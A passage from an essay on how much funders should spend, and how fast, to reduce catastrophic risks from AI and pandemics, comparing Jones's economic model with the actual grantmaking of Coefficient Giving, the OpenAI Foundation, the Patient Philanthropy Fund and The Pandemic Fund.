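Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The average result was 8.1% of GDP, and about two thirds of the runs gave at least 1%. But a third gave exactly zero, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. Someone who doesn't know which run describes the real world has to choose a single amount, and the best choice could be higher or lower than the 8.1% average.

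The weakest input is effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much a given sum lowers the risk. If money were a fifth as effective as Jones's main case assumes, the best amount to spend would be zero. His result is good evidence that a 1% risk would justify very large spending if money could reduce it much, but not that money can. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly finds that an ideal planner facing a 1% risk would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to remove it. That is the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, and no available measure would do so.

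In an article on Jones's work, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### What large funders are doing

Coefficient Giving projects that its AI grants will pass $1 billion in 2026, which is about a third of 1% of that sum. These grants are growing very fast. It committed $352 million to AI in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It approved $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, its largest AI safety grant so far, and another grant of $10 million twelve days after the first conversation. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and that it is preparing for larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

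Its biggest donors also want to go faster. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna regrets being slow to fund work on lead poisoning. The delay came partly from a decision to wait for more data, and children suffered permanent harm in the meantime. This is one case, and donors rarely tell interviewers about times when waiting saved them from a bad grant. But it shows that an experienced funder can wait too long for information even about a well-understood danger. Tuna gave no date by which she and Moskovitz expect to have spent their fortune.

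At Coefficient Giving, one team plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others are organised by subject and hedge between early and late dates. The organisation's head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI arrives late.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the AI company, is starting more slowly relative to its promises. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor announced in March 2026 that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience". At $1 billion a year, the commitment would take 25 years to fulfil, though Taylor describes a quick expansion and the foundation was still looking for an executive director. Only part of the money will go to the threats considered here. AI resilience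 includes biosecurity and the safety of AI models, but also the effects of AI on children, and Taylor gave no separate budget for any of them.

At least one fund, Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, is designed to wait. It has about $3.2 million in a global share index and will make large grants only when an extraordinary need or opportunity arises. Until then, it gives away less than 1% a year to keep in practice. Its 2025 grant was $5,393 to METR. In *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), Founders Pledge argues for waiting because investments grow, better opportunities appear as knowledge improves, sudden threats require ready money, and governments and other donors neglect the distant future. It accepts that progress in AI has led some donors to reconsider, and advises those who see AI as more urgent to divide their money between this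 fund and another that spends now.

The reserve is far too small for the emergencies it is meant for. Its capital is roughly what Coefficient Giving commits to AI safety in a day, and about 3% of the $100 million at which the reserve would become an independent charity. Most of the money that could be spent on a later danger belongs to donors who haven't spent it yet.

Governments have a much larger role in pandemic preparedness. In February 2026, The Pandemic Fund, an international fund that helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, announced $499.6 million for 20 projects. That is more than three times what Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by the time of its update. The Pandemic Fund expects the grants to bring in another $4 billion, though some of that money might have gone to the same work anyway. The largest sums tend to come after a disaster has begun. Jones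 estimates that during Covid-19 the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people exposed to it.

### Where practice departs from the models

If the funder in the two-decade example spread her first-decade money evenly over ten years, she would spend about 5.7% of her original budget each year, or 7.9% if pandemic defences last. Coefficient Giving is currently spending on AI at least roughly as fast, at 5% to more than 30% a year, depending on how much of the fortune is meant for AI. The OpenAI Foundation would be slower if it spent only its planned minimum for the first year, which is 4% of its $25 billion commitment. The Patient Philanthropy Fund spends almost nothing.

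These differences don't show that any of them is making a mistake, because diminishing returns depend on everybody's combined spending on a threat. If other people were already spending $200 million on AI, $100 million on pandemics and $100 million on nuclear war in the first decade of the example, a donor with another $100 million should give all of it to AI. The ideal division of the combined $500 million would give AI $375 million, and her whole donation would bring AI's total to only $300 million. For the same reason, it can be sensible for a fund to wait while nearly everyone else is spending, as in Trammell's model of patient and impatient funders.

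Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants gave AI about five times as much as biosecurity. In the example, the best ratio for the first decade is six to one if pandemic defences wear out and six to four if they last, so the grants are close to the first ratio and far from the second. Government spending on pandemics is one good reason to give biosecurity a smaller share. But much of that money prepares for natural outbreaks, and a funder who mainly fears engineered viruses should count only the part that would also help against them.

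The biggest gap, between about $1 billion and Jones's $310 billion, is partly due to limits on how quickly a field can grow. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by its own staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. Its AI grants doubled in 2025 and almost tripled in 2026. Even if they doubled every year from now on, they would take more than eight years to reach $310 billion, which is most of the decade in which Jones's spending is supposed to take effect. A government that wanted to spend at that level in 2035 would have to start training people and building organisations many years earlier.

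A limit of this kind costs a single funder less than she might expect. If the field in the two-decade example could absorb only 40% of her budget in the first decade instead of the ideal 57%, she would lose the equivalent of about 6% of her money, as long as she still divided each decade's spending between the threats in the right proportions. Giving the other 17% to organisations that can't use it well could easily waste more than that.
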